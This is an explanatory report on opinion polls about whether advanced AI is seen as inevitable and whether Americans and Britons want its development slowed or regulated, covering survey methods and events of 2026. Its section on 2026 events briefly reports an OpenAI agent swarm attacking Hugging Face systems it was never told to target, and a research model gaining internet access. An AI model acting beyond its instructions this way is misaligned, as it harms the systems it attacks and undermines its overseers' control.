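# Public belief that AI is inevitable and public support for slowing its development

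## What it means to think AI is inevitable and still want it slowed

Opinion polls tend to find that most people expect companies to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and that most want companies to go more slowly and under stricter rules than they do now. People who think nothing can stop AI may also give up trying to influence it, in which case wide support for slowing it would create little political pressure.

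In autumn 2025, the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 75% expected somebody to develop such systems, while 15% expected something to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of the same sample supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. The pattern predates ChatGPT. Zhang (2019) found that Americans saw a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that outdo the typical person at almost all economically useful tasks) within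 ten years, but expressed only mixed support for developing it.

A person can think AI is inevitable and still want it slowed without contradicting themselves. For example, a woman who learns that her town plans a main road past her house may be sure the council will build it, yet want it built later, with a lower speed limit and a crossing by the school. Her certainty doesn't oblige her to change her mind about what the council should do. If she expects the road mainly because she thinks the council will ignore objections, her prediction may even be part of her complaint. Something similar may help explain the AI figures, since around half of the 2025 respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards.

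### Four beliefs behind one word

People use "inevitable" for at least four beliefs about AI, and they differ a good deal in what they leave a citizen to do.

In its mildest sense, "AI is inevitable" is a forecast that somebody will build advanced AI. It leaves open whether anyone could prevent that. Similarly, a woman who expects a road to be built may think that a few hundred angry letters would stop it, but doubt that anyone will write them.

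A stronger belief is that nobody could prevent advanced AI, whatever the public or governments do. The term "perceived inevitability" is best kept for this belief. Suppose a town council has signed a contract to build a road and cannot get out of it. Campaigning against the road would be a waste of time, but residents could still campaign for a crossing. People can also be certain that something will happen without knowing when. Most proposals to slow AI concern when it arrives and under what conditions, so a person can think advanced AI is unavoidable and still support slowing it.

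Another belief is that people like me cannot influence how AI develops. Political scientists study this as political efficacy, which has an internal side (I can take part in politics competently) and an external side (institutions will respond if I do). Someone low in external efficacy may think a planned road could be stopped, but only by a landowner who knows the mayor. This belief can discourage every kind of political action, including asking for a crossing on the road. But a resident who thinks her own letter would be useless may still think that an association of four hundred residents would get a hearing, and researchers call that confidence collective efficacy. Action seems pointless as a way to change anything only to someone who thinks that neither she nor any group she could join will alter how AI develops. Some people in that position will still protest out of anger or conscience.

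Finally, "inevitable" can mean that AI is already everywhere and will stay. People often argue about technologies that are already in use. In Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside, denied that AI must be "embedded in every aspect of our lives", even if the underlying technology persists. Arun Bahl, who runs an AI company, thought some version of AI was inevitable and added that "we have choice". The permanence of today's chatbots also doesn't settle whether anyone will build far more capable systems.

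The belief that nobody could prevent AI often rests on an older idea, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops along a path set by its own logic and that societies can only adapt. In the strong version, an invention arrives once the necessary knowledge exists, regardless of who is in charge. A weaker version accepts that people choose between designs, but holds that once a technology spreads, it changes work, law and habits in ways nobody voted for. Executives at several leading AI laboratories told Axios something close to the strong version, comparing AI's inevitability to that of the internet. Karpf (2026) disagrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is.

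People can easily confuse determinism with an argument about competition. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) noted that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that rivalry at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from the White House hold them back. People created these obstacles, and if each company would slow down provided that the others did too, a rule binding all of them could change the outcome. A citizen who thinks AI is unstoppable because of the race has in effect identified the problem that policy would need to fix, though she may well doubt that any government will fix it.

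### The fatalism hypothesis and its rival

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever one does, so acting is pointless. The fatalism hypothesis about AI is that people who hear that nobody can prevent advanced AI come to believe it, which lowers their sense of political efficacy. Because action seems useless, they would then sign fewer petitions, contact officials less and vote on other issues. If enough people did this, politicians would feel less pressure to act, and the belief would become partly self-fulfilling.

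In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the conviction that AI must end in doom as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He made this psychological claim in passing, and it concerns disaster rather than the development of AI. In the same essay he called humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", so one can evidently believe both that AI is coming and that its results are still open.

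A person who thinks advanced AI is unavoidable may still believe that her government can license, tax or delay it, so her sense of political efficacy need not fall. Even if it does fall, her political engagement may not change much, because people also vote and protest out of duty, habit or loyalty to friends. And most people do very little about most political issues, so if AI ranks low among their concerns (pollsters call this low salience), they had no engagement to withdraw.

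The rival hypothesis is that believing AI is coming makes people more likely to want rules. While AI seems preventable, opponents can hope to prevent it and people with no strong view can ignore it. Once its development seems certain, people can only argue about the conditions under which it happens, which then seem urgent. Bryson Gillette wrote of the 2025 results that Americans want strong safeguards "even with the perceived inevitability of development". Under the rival hypothesis, they want safeguards because development seems inevitable. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. Respondents also said only whether and how they thought development would happen, which falls short of saying that nobody could stop it.

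These hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what people do and the other what they want. A person could become keener on regulation and less willing to spend an evening on it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. They used a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, and the vast majority of its public-opinion questions concerned what people think, meaning their knowledge and evaluative beliefs. So a large majority for regulation is poor evidence against fatalism. To test the chain, researchers have to measure engagement itself, and preferably how it changes when beliefs about inevitability change.

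### How to read the polls and experiments

A poll estimates the views of a population from a sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, for instance because the pollster picks home addresses at random. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer to take surveys, often for small payments. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences the pollster has not measured. This is a particular worry in polls about AI, because people who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

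The margin of error expresses how far a result might stray through the luck of the draw. For a share $p$ in a simple random sample of $n$ people, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a sample of 2,000 people and a share of one half, the margin of sampling error is 2.2 percentage points, the figure Bryson Gillette gives. For a subgroup of 300 it is 5.7 points, so many of the subgroup differences that make headlines may be noise. The formula doesn't cover errors from biased recruitment or leading questions. Bryson Gillette recruited respondents by text message and through an online panel, so its 2.2 points are best read as a minimum.

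The wording of a poll question can shift the result by more than the margin of error, and Dreksler and colleagues stress how heavily AI polls depend on framing. Questions about inevitability can sound alike but measure different beliefs. For example, a person can answer yes to both "Will companies develop expert-level AI?" and "Could the government stop companies from developing expert-level AI?"

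The other mistake is to treat a correlation as an effect. In the 2025 survey, 80% of college-educated adults expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, compared with 72% of those without a college education. College graduates also vote and write to officials more often than other people. A pollster might therefore find that people who expect expert-level AI are more politically active, even though the belief didn't make them so. Causation can also run the other way, as when a person who gave up on politics years ago calls AI unstoppable to justify staying uninvolved.

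Survey experiments deal with this problem. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to read either a text arguing that nobody can stop AI or a neutral text, then asks everyone the same questions, such as whether they would sign a petition. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out nearly alike in a large enough sample, and the researcher can attribute a difference in their answers to the texts. However, reading one paragraph in a paid survey only weakly resembles hearing the same message for years, and saying that one would sign a petition takes less commitment than signing it.

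### The events of 2026

Events since the 2025 survey have given people reasons both to believe and to doubt that AI is unstoppable. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, nobody had told the swarm to target some of the systems it attacked. On 18 August Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. On 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful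 CEOs hit the brakes*, although Elon Musk, one of those who backed Amodei, thought research itself was unlikely to slow. President Donald Trump refused to support a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported his view that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed the refusal to rivalry with China and described Congress as divided and inactive. Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

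That short pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In November the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, a piece openly hostile to the president, said promises to regulate AI were central to winning campaigns in Nevada, Texas and Ohio. The same month, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei also published a sequel to his essay, suggesting that government should have the authority to block training or releases. Axios'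 *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted on 2 December that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since his first essay.

The pauses are evidence that companies can stop training when they choose to, which counts against the belief that nobody could prevent advanced AI. But the quick return to training and the president's refusal may strengthen the belief that ordinary people have no say in it. People polled in 2025 answered before any of this happened, so the date of a poll matters here almost as much as its wording.

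## What polls find about whether people expect advanced AI to be built

Much of the evidence on whether the public expects advanced AI comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 respondents between 29 September and 5 October and says it selected all of them at random, but a random draw from an online panel reaches only people who joined the panel. Because the institute is an advocacy group, it also matters what respondents read before they answered.

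### What respondents read first

Few people have a settled idea of what "expert-level AI" means, so Bryson Gillette described it to respondents. The description listed tasks such systems could do on their own, including running research projects from start to finish, diagnosing and treating patients as well as specialist doctors, carrying out business plans over several years and drafting binding contracts. It named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies "actively working to develop" such systems. Bryson Gillette also told respondents that people disagree about whether anyone should develop them, with proponents pointing to benefits and critics to risks.

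The survey described superhuman AI as able to make scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, devise plans that outmanoeuvre human organizations, and design better versions of itself. Respondents were also told that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, and that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

These texts may have raised expectations, since reading that four famous companies are working on a technology gives people a reason to think one of them will succeed. Bryson Gillette reports no comparison group that answered without the descriptions, so the size of any effect is unknown. But few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though the description attributed roughly that view to many researchers, so they didn't simply repeat what they had read.

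It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute would want a high figure here. A campaign against superhuman AI benefits if the public thinks such AI is close, but suffers if people conclude that campaigning is useless. The institute called the survey, to its knowledge, the first large public one on US attitudes to developing systems of this kind. That claim is slightly overstated, because Zhang had asked Americans about high-level machine intelligence some years earlier.

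### Developed or prevented

For expert-level AI, 75% expected somebody to develop it, 15% expected something to prevent it, and 10% were unsure. For superhuman AI, which would far outdo the best humans at nearly everything, the figures were 67%, 23% and 11%. People who expected superhuman AI to be developed therefore outnumbered those who expected it to be prevented by almost three to one.

Bryson Gillette's "prevented" category combined people who thought technical progress would fall short with people who thought government would step in. Someone who expects current methods to stall may not expect government to act. The rise from 15% to 23% between the two kinds of AI could therefore mean that more people expect governments to block superhuman systems, or just that more people find such systems implausible.

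The "developed" answers also mix several beliefs. A respondent who thinks Congress could quickly stop the companies but won't would give the same answer as one who thinks nothing could stop them. The question therefore measures a forecast, the mildest of the four beliefs.

About half of all respondents expected expert-level AI to be developed with minimal safeguards, and this was the most common answer for superhuman AI. Since 75% expected expert-level AI at all, roughly a quarter of the sample expected it to be developed with more care. Respondents were therefore pessimistic about how companies will build AI as well as whether they will. Governments can more easily change how AI is built than whether it is built, since a rule on testing doesn't require anyone to stop developing the technology.

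The Future of Life Institute reports that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, or by autumn 2027, and that the same share expected superhuman AI within five years.

The answers about dates are a reason to interpret the other results cautiously. Very few people chose "never" for either kind of AI, although 15% had said that something would prevent expert-level AI and 23% had said so of superhuman AI. If those people meant that it would never exist, most of them should have chosen "never". Perhaps some took "prevented" to mean "delayed for a long time", and others chose "not sure" when asked for a date. Many people had also probably not thought about the matter before the survey and could easily have changed their answers, so the 75% might have been 70% or 80% if they had been asked 15 minutes later.

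### Who expects advanced AI

The breakdowns below are percentages of each group. The remainder were unsure.

| Group | Expert-level AI: developed | Expert-level AI: prevented | Superhuman AI: developed | Superhuman AI: prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75 | 15 | 67 | 23 |
| Democrats | 73 | 17 | 65 | 27 |
| Independents | 84 | 8 | 71 | 18 |
| Republicans | 72 | 18 | 67 | 22 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 67 | 21 | 65 | 25 |
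| $50,000 to $100,000 | 76 | 16 | 64 | 26 |
| $100,000 or more | 82 | 11 | 74 | 18 |
| Aged 18 to 54 | 72 | 20 | 64 | 28 |
| Aged 55 or over | 79 | 9 | 70 | 14 |
| Says they have no knowledge of AI | 65 | 13 | 57 | 20 |
| Basic understanding | 76 | 12 | 70 | 17 |
| Working knowledge | 78 | 15 | 70 | 24 |
| Advanced or expert knowledge | 71 | 25 | 59 | 36 |

To judge whether a gap between two groups is more than luck, one needs the margin for a difference, which is wider than the margin for either group alone. For shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in simple random samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people it is

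$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If the poorest and richest income groups had 500 members each, the margin of error on the gap between their 67% and 82% would be about 5 points, so a 15-point gap would be very unlikely to be chance. The one-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on expert-level AI could easily be chance.

Democrats and Republicans agree on this question, though they disagree on many political ones. Independents were the outliers, with 84% expecting expert-level AI. Older people were also less likely than younger people to think that something would prevent it, so these figures don't support the common picture of the young as resigned to AI and the old as resistant to it.

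Respondents who claimed no knowledge of AI were often unsure whether advanced AI would be developed. Surprisingly, those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were the most likely to expect its development to be prevented, at 25% for expert-level AI and 36% for superhuman AI. They may know about technical obstacles that others don't, or they may overrate their knowledge. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since respondents who did well on a test of what AI can already do leaned strongly towards expecting advanced AI to be developed.

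### Polls that use the word "inevitable"

Very few pollsters have used the word "inevitable" when asking people about AI. Morning Consult did so in a poll for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber reports that 29% of respondents described AI as inevitable, and a chart caption presents this as the most common description. The Chamber's account is undated, but its chart file names contain "102017", which suggests October 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

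More than half of those respondents said they knew "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI. The Chamber's examples of the technology were car navigation, computer assistants and film recommendations. A person who called AI inevitable in 2017 probably meant that such products would spread, which 68% expected to some degree within five years, and perhaps, to a lesser extent, that AI was here to stay. Comparing the 29% with the 75% from 2025 therefore doesn't show that belief in inevitability has more than doubled.

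In a September 2025 Live Science poll of 1,787 readers, 46% wanted to stop AI development now because the risks were too great, and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought the question didn't matter because AI would never reach the singularity, the point at which it outgrows human intelligence and control. Live Science headlined the results *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* and announced that readers believed it was too late to stop the progression of AI, but none of these figures is the share of readers who thought so.

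The "too late" in the headline came from the comments. Live Science reports that most commenters thought things had gone too far even to consider a delay, but commenters are a small and vocal minority of any readership. The voters were also self-selected, and Afifi-Sabet invited them to vote, in *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, by asking whether to stop the technology before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". The percentages are therefore not a reliable measure of public opinion, and a vote to stop AI doesn't show whether the voter thinks it can be stopped.

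One reader commented that AI was an international arms race with no good way to stop it, then added that safeguards were necessary, and later welcomed another reader's proposals for taxing AI companies. The reader apparently saw no conflict between believing AI is inevitable and supporting regulation, though one example doesn't show how common this combination is.

In other cases, "inevitable" is the analyst's word. Bevan (2026) wrote in *To AI or Not To AI?* that Americans see the expansion of AI "as all but inevitable". The nearest figure he cites is an Ipsos finding that 63% of US adults expect to use AI tools more in future, but people can expect to use AI more without believing that its expansion is inevitable. YouGov, writing about open-ended interviews in the United Kingdom, likewise described learning about AI as something people can do "in the face of possibly inevitable change".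 That phrase is YouGov's commentary, not a count of people who held that belief.

### AI as something already here

Polls provide better evidence on how much people think AI already affects their lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by random telephone dialling in March 2026. Half said AI affected their daily lives a lot (21%) or somewhat (29%), while 30% said only a little and 17% not at all. A month earlier, Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reported that 58% of 1,741 voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years before.

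The two results differ partly because the questions and samples differ. "Noticeably different" is easier to agree with than "a lot", and registered or likely voters differ from adults as a whole. In both results, a large minority reported that AI had changed little for them. If "inevitable" means that AI is already everywhere, many Americans had not noticed this in their own homes in early 2026.

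People may not have chosen much of the AI they encounter. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 62% of US adults in June 2025 thought they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Yet *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 51% did not use AI chatbots at all in February 2026, and only 24% used them daily. Someone who never opens ChatGPT still gets an AI summary above their search results and speaks to an automated agent when calling the bank.

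These questions are about today's products, and people can answer them without any view about expert-level or superhuman AI. Still, daily contact with a technology they didn't ask for could plausibly make people feel they have no say in it.

### Control over AI in one's own life

In a survey for the Pew Research Center, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,023 adults how much control they felt they had over the presence of AI in their lives. Only 13% said they had substantial control, 30% said they had some, and 57% said they had little or none. The survey used a probability sample, which makes it better evidence than a poll of volunteers.

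Of the four beliefs, this comes closest to "people like me cannot influence how AI develops", but it is narrower because it concerns the use of AI in a person's own life. A woman may have no say in whether software screens her job application and still think that her vote helps decide whether the state licenses AI companies. A man who has switched off every AI feature on his phone may feel in control at home but powerless over what OpenAI builds next.

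Among the same respondents, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024. Another 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were unsure, down from 26%. The growing wish for control may suggest that feelings of powerlessness had not yet turned into resignation. However, Kennedy and colleagues' questions don't show whether anyone tried to get more control.

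### Trust in governments to control AI

Pollsters have asked more often about governments than about citizens. In 2026 Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively (The Next Web, 2026). Bevan cites a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate" AI.

British figures are bleaker. For *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025. Of these, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who chose "not at all", the strongest answer. Only 18% expressed any trust. Stone compares this with an estimate from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that 59% distrust the government in general. People seem to distrust the government more on AI than in general, although the two figures come from different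 surveys with different wording.

These answers don't show that respondents think AI is unstoppable, even if only a government could stop it. Regulating a technology well is harder than blocking it. A government might be unable to write good rules for AI in hospitals but still able to refuse planning permission for a data centre. The distrust also concerns one government at a time, so a British respondent may think her own ministers are helpless because the large laboratories are American.

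The answers also depend on who is in office. The Next Web cites an earlier Pew survey from March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. The question probably measured trust in the current government more than belief about whether AI can be controlled at all, since the two parties gave almost the same forecasts about expert-level AI that autumn.

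Confidence in regulators is related to external political efficacy but differs from it, because a government can listen carefully to its citizens and still fail. Stone tries to separate the two, arguing that the British think their government is competent enough to act but fear that the technology industry has captured its leaders. That fits his five focus groups, where an NHS clinician said that the industry had in effect written Labour's position. He may be right about the reason for the distrust, but the survey fits his argument less well, because the 80% expressed distrust in the government's *ability* to control AI.

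His focus groups show how differently people can respond to the same sense of capture. One retired man said, "Collectively we have power, but the 1% control the 99%." He believed in collective efficacy in principle but saw little of it in practice. A policy researcher reasoned that because only governments can make rules, people must demand a government capable of making them. She said that abandoning rules because one had given up on government "would be surrender". Both would probably count among the 80%, though only the retired man sounds fatalistic.

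### Could anybody stop it?

None of these polls measured whether people think anyone could prevent advanced AI from being built, which is the belief the fatalism hypothesis depends on. Pollsters have measured related beliefs. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, but not whether anyone could overrule those people. AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys on AI, lists an older US survey in which 51% believed that "humans won't be able to control AI". That statement is about machines escaping control after they are built, so someone could agree with it and still be confident that a law could stop anyone from building them.

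Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write in the introduction that it is essential to understand whether people "feel they influence AI's development", but their report includes no question about this. The closest questions are moral ones. For instance, 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, while 46% disagreed. These answers don't show whether people think anyone could take that power away.

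The Future of Life Institute survey sets an upper limit on the share of people who believe advanced AI is inevitable. Anyone who believes that expert-level AI will be developed whatever the public or governments do must also expect it to be developed. If respondents answered consistently, no more than about 75% can have held that belief about expert-level AI, and no more than about 67% about superhuman AI. The true shares could be far lower. If half of those who expected expert-level AI thought a determined government could stop it but doubted that one would try, only about 37% would have considered it inevitable, and the published results would be the same.

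All of these polls also predate the pauses of 2026. The latest, Quinnipiac's, ended on 23 March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face and nearly five months before OpenAI said it had paused frontier training. When respondents predicted what AI companies would do, they had not yet seen a leading one pause training for safety reasons and resume soon afterward.

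## What polls find about support for slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling venture of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults from a probability-based panel on 24–28 September 2026, shortly after Amodei called for a slower pace and Trump refused to back one. In the poll, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

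Other pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development in different words. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February 2026. YouGov asked two versions for *The Economist*, one in early May (YouGov, 2026) and one in a poll that ended on 1 June (YouGov, 2026, in a later article). Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and speed (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025), and so did the Axios Harris poll (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). YouGov also interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a week before the AP-NORC poll.

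| Dates | Pollster and sample | Answers on offer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US is developing too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% | Labow; Los Angeles Times |
| 16–18 September 2026 | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults | Several, including slowing AI and stopping it completely | Most want to slow it, very few to stop it | CBS News |
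| 29 May–1 June 2026 | Economist/YouGov, US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, too slowly | 65%, 22%, 1% | YouGov |
| 9–11 May 2026 | Economist/YouGov, US adults | AI development is moving too fast, about right, too slow | 71%, 27%, 2% | YouGov |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew, 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% | Pew Research Center |
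| Reported 3 February 2026 | Fox News, voters | The use of AI is moving "too quickly", about right | About 60%, about 33% | Bevan |
| 12–15 December 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage potential risks to the US, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, about 20% | Balara |
| 2025 | Axios Harris, Americans | Companies should create AI slowly and get it right first time even if that delays breakthroughs, or develop it quickly even if that means mistakes | 77%, 23% | Axios |

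### How the choice of answers changes the result

When pollsters offer only two answers, 77% to 80% of respondents choose the slower or more careful one. When they add "about right" as an option, 60% to 71% say that AI is moving too fast. Support looks close to a consensus in the two-answer polls, but the polls with a third option show a sizeable minority who see no need for change.

Comparing two of the polls gives a rough idea of how people who think AI's pace is about right answer when they must choose between slow and fast development. In early May, 71% told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow. Axios, whose figures include no middle option, reports 77% for slow and 23% for fast. If the same people had answered both questions, and everyone who found AI too fast had chosen "slowly" and everyone who found it too slow had chosen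 "quickly", the 27% in the middle would have split into 6 points for slow development and 21 for fast. The same calculation with AP-NORC's and Fox's figures gives about 16 points for caution and 12 for speed. These polls were months apart and differed in other ways, so the calculations show only that leaving out the middle option can add anything from a few points to about 16 to support for going slowly.

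Fox's wording of the two sides also probably favored caution. "Careful" is a positive word, and a voter who wants AI developed both carefully and fast can't say so. Balara's headline says voters want to "go slow", but the 80% is better evidence that they want care than that they want slowness. Axios' version is fairer because it gives each answer a drawback, either delayed breakthroughs or mistakes. Even so, "get it right the first time" implies a result that no company could guarantee.

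Results also depend on whether a poll offers a "not sure" option. This probably explains why the share saying too fast went from 71% to 65% between two YouGov polls within three weeks. The answers to the first add up to 100% and those to the second to only 88%, which suggests that the second had such an option. Among people who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% said too fast and 25% about right, almost the same as in the first. Pew's February figures, recalculated in the same way, are 75% and 23%. American opinion on this question therefore seems to have been steady through the first half of 2026, with roughly one adult in seven having no view.

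The polls show no increase in the share who thought AI was moving too fast, although the events of that summer would be expected to cause one. AP-NORC's 64% came after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's essay. Hardly anyone in that poll declined to answer, so the comparable figure is about 74%. The share who thought AI was moving too slowly was higher, at 8% against 1% or 2%. However, it is far from certain that concern fell, because AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have made some people think of foreign competitors, and a change of pollster can move a result by several points.

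Two of the questions about speed measure something slightly different from support for slowing AI development. The Fox poll that Bevan cites asked about the *use* of AI, so a teacher who dislikes getting essays written by chatbots could answer "too quickly" without having a view on how fast companies should develop new models. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38% said about as fast and 8% not as fast. People who are surprised by the pace may still welcome it, so this result can't count as support for slowing.

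Support for slowing AI also predates most of the AI that people now use. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development, 8% preferred to speed it up, and a fifth chose neither, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* noted in 2024 that the institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, which might have influenced the result. But Pew, AP-NORC and Fox News, which do not campaign on the issue, have since found majorities of a similar size.

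### Too fast, slow down, regulate, pause, stop

People who support slowing AI may want developers to slow down voluntarily, governments to enforce limits, a pause until someone has checked that AI is safe, or a permanent end to its development. These positions are often treated as one opinion, although support for them differs.

Thinking that AI is developing too fast is different from wanting it slowed. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", but AP-NORC had asked them only whether it was developing too quickly. Someone could agree with that and want more help for workers to adapt, or could doubt that anyone is able to slow it. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who fears that self-driving lorries will take his job. "I really don't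 have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve." Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican from Albuquerque, also thought that AI "progresses fast on its own" once the ball is rolling, but concluded that the speed didn't really bother her. Both seem to regard AI's progress as something that happens by itself.

Majorities have favoured slowing AI development when pollsters have asked about it directly, as the AI Policy Institute did in 2023 and CBS News did in 2026.

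Regulation is at least as popular. In March 2026, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate how people use AI, up from 69% in April 2025, while 13% said it was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens at about the same time and found that 65% thought the government had done "too little". In October 2026, two-thirds of 2,545 adults told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that the federal government wasn't doing enough, while 22% said it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37%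 called it very urgent.

Regulating a technology doesn't always slow it. A law against faked intimate images would hardly delay the next model, but a requirement to pass safety tests before each release might delay it by months. A person can also want both strict rules and fast progress, just as many people want both strict aviation rules and more flights. The Future of Life Institute's respondents endorsed "slow, heavily regulated" development, which combines the two, so their answers don't show whether they cared more about slowing AI or regulating it.

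People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the December 2025 Fox poll, the same voters who favoured caution by four to one split between the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Another 11% chose the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation at all. Most of those who chose the industry presumably also wanted it to slow down. Balara notes that women and younger voters, two of the groups most in favour of a slower pace, also preferred to let the industry monitor its own technology. CBS News found that people thought companies and government should share the responsibility, but tended not to trust companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves.

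The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of respondents favoured halting the development of advanced AI immediately until safety is proven. About as many people say AI is moving too fast, which is surprising because a halt is a much more drastic measure. The condition probably explains much of the support. "Until safety is proven" makes the halt sound short and sensible, and makes opposing it sound like wanting unproven systems. But there is no agreement on what would prove a superhuman system safe, and if no proof is possible, the pause never ends. Some respondents may have imagined a delay of a few months, while others knowingly chose something close to a ban.

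Support is much lower for a permanent halt. CBS News reports that very few Americans think anyone should stop AI completely. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, made the same point to TIME in 2024, saying that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". His statement is more believable because his institute campaigns for caution. The exception is a 2025 Live Science poll in which 46% of readers voted to stop AI, but they had volunteered to take part and the poll asked about extinction.

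Colson's remark is ambiguous. People may reject a complete stop because they think it is impossible, or because they don't want to lose what AI could do for them. CBS News favours the second explanation, pointing to hopes for medical discoveries and the perceived need to compete. Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations by asking people whether they would stop AI if they could, and then whether they think anyone can.

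Polls about data centres, which AI companies need, are a more concrete test of support for slowing AI. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community. YouGov, which told respondents what a data centre is, found 60% against a local one and 24% in favour. A moratorium on data centres would probably slow AI more than many laws would. But people also object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills, so their opposition only partly reflects their views on the pace of AI.

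### What people want to slow

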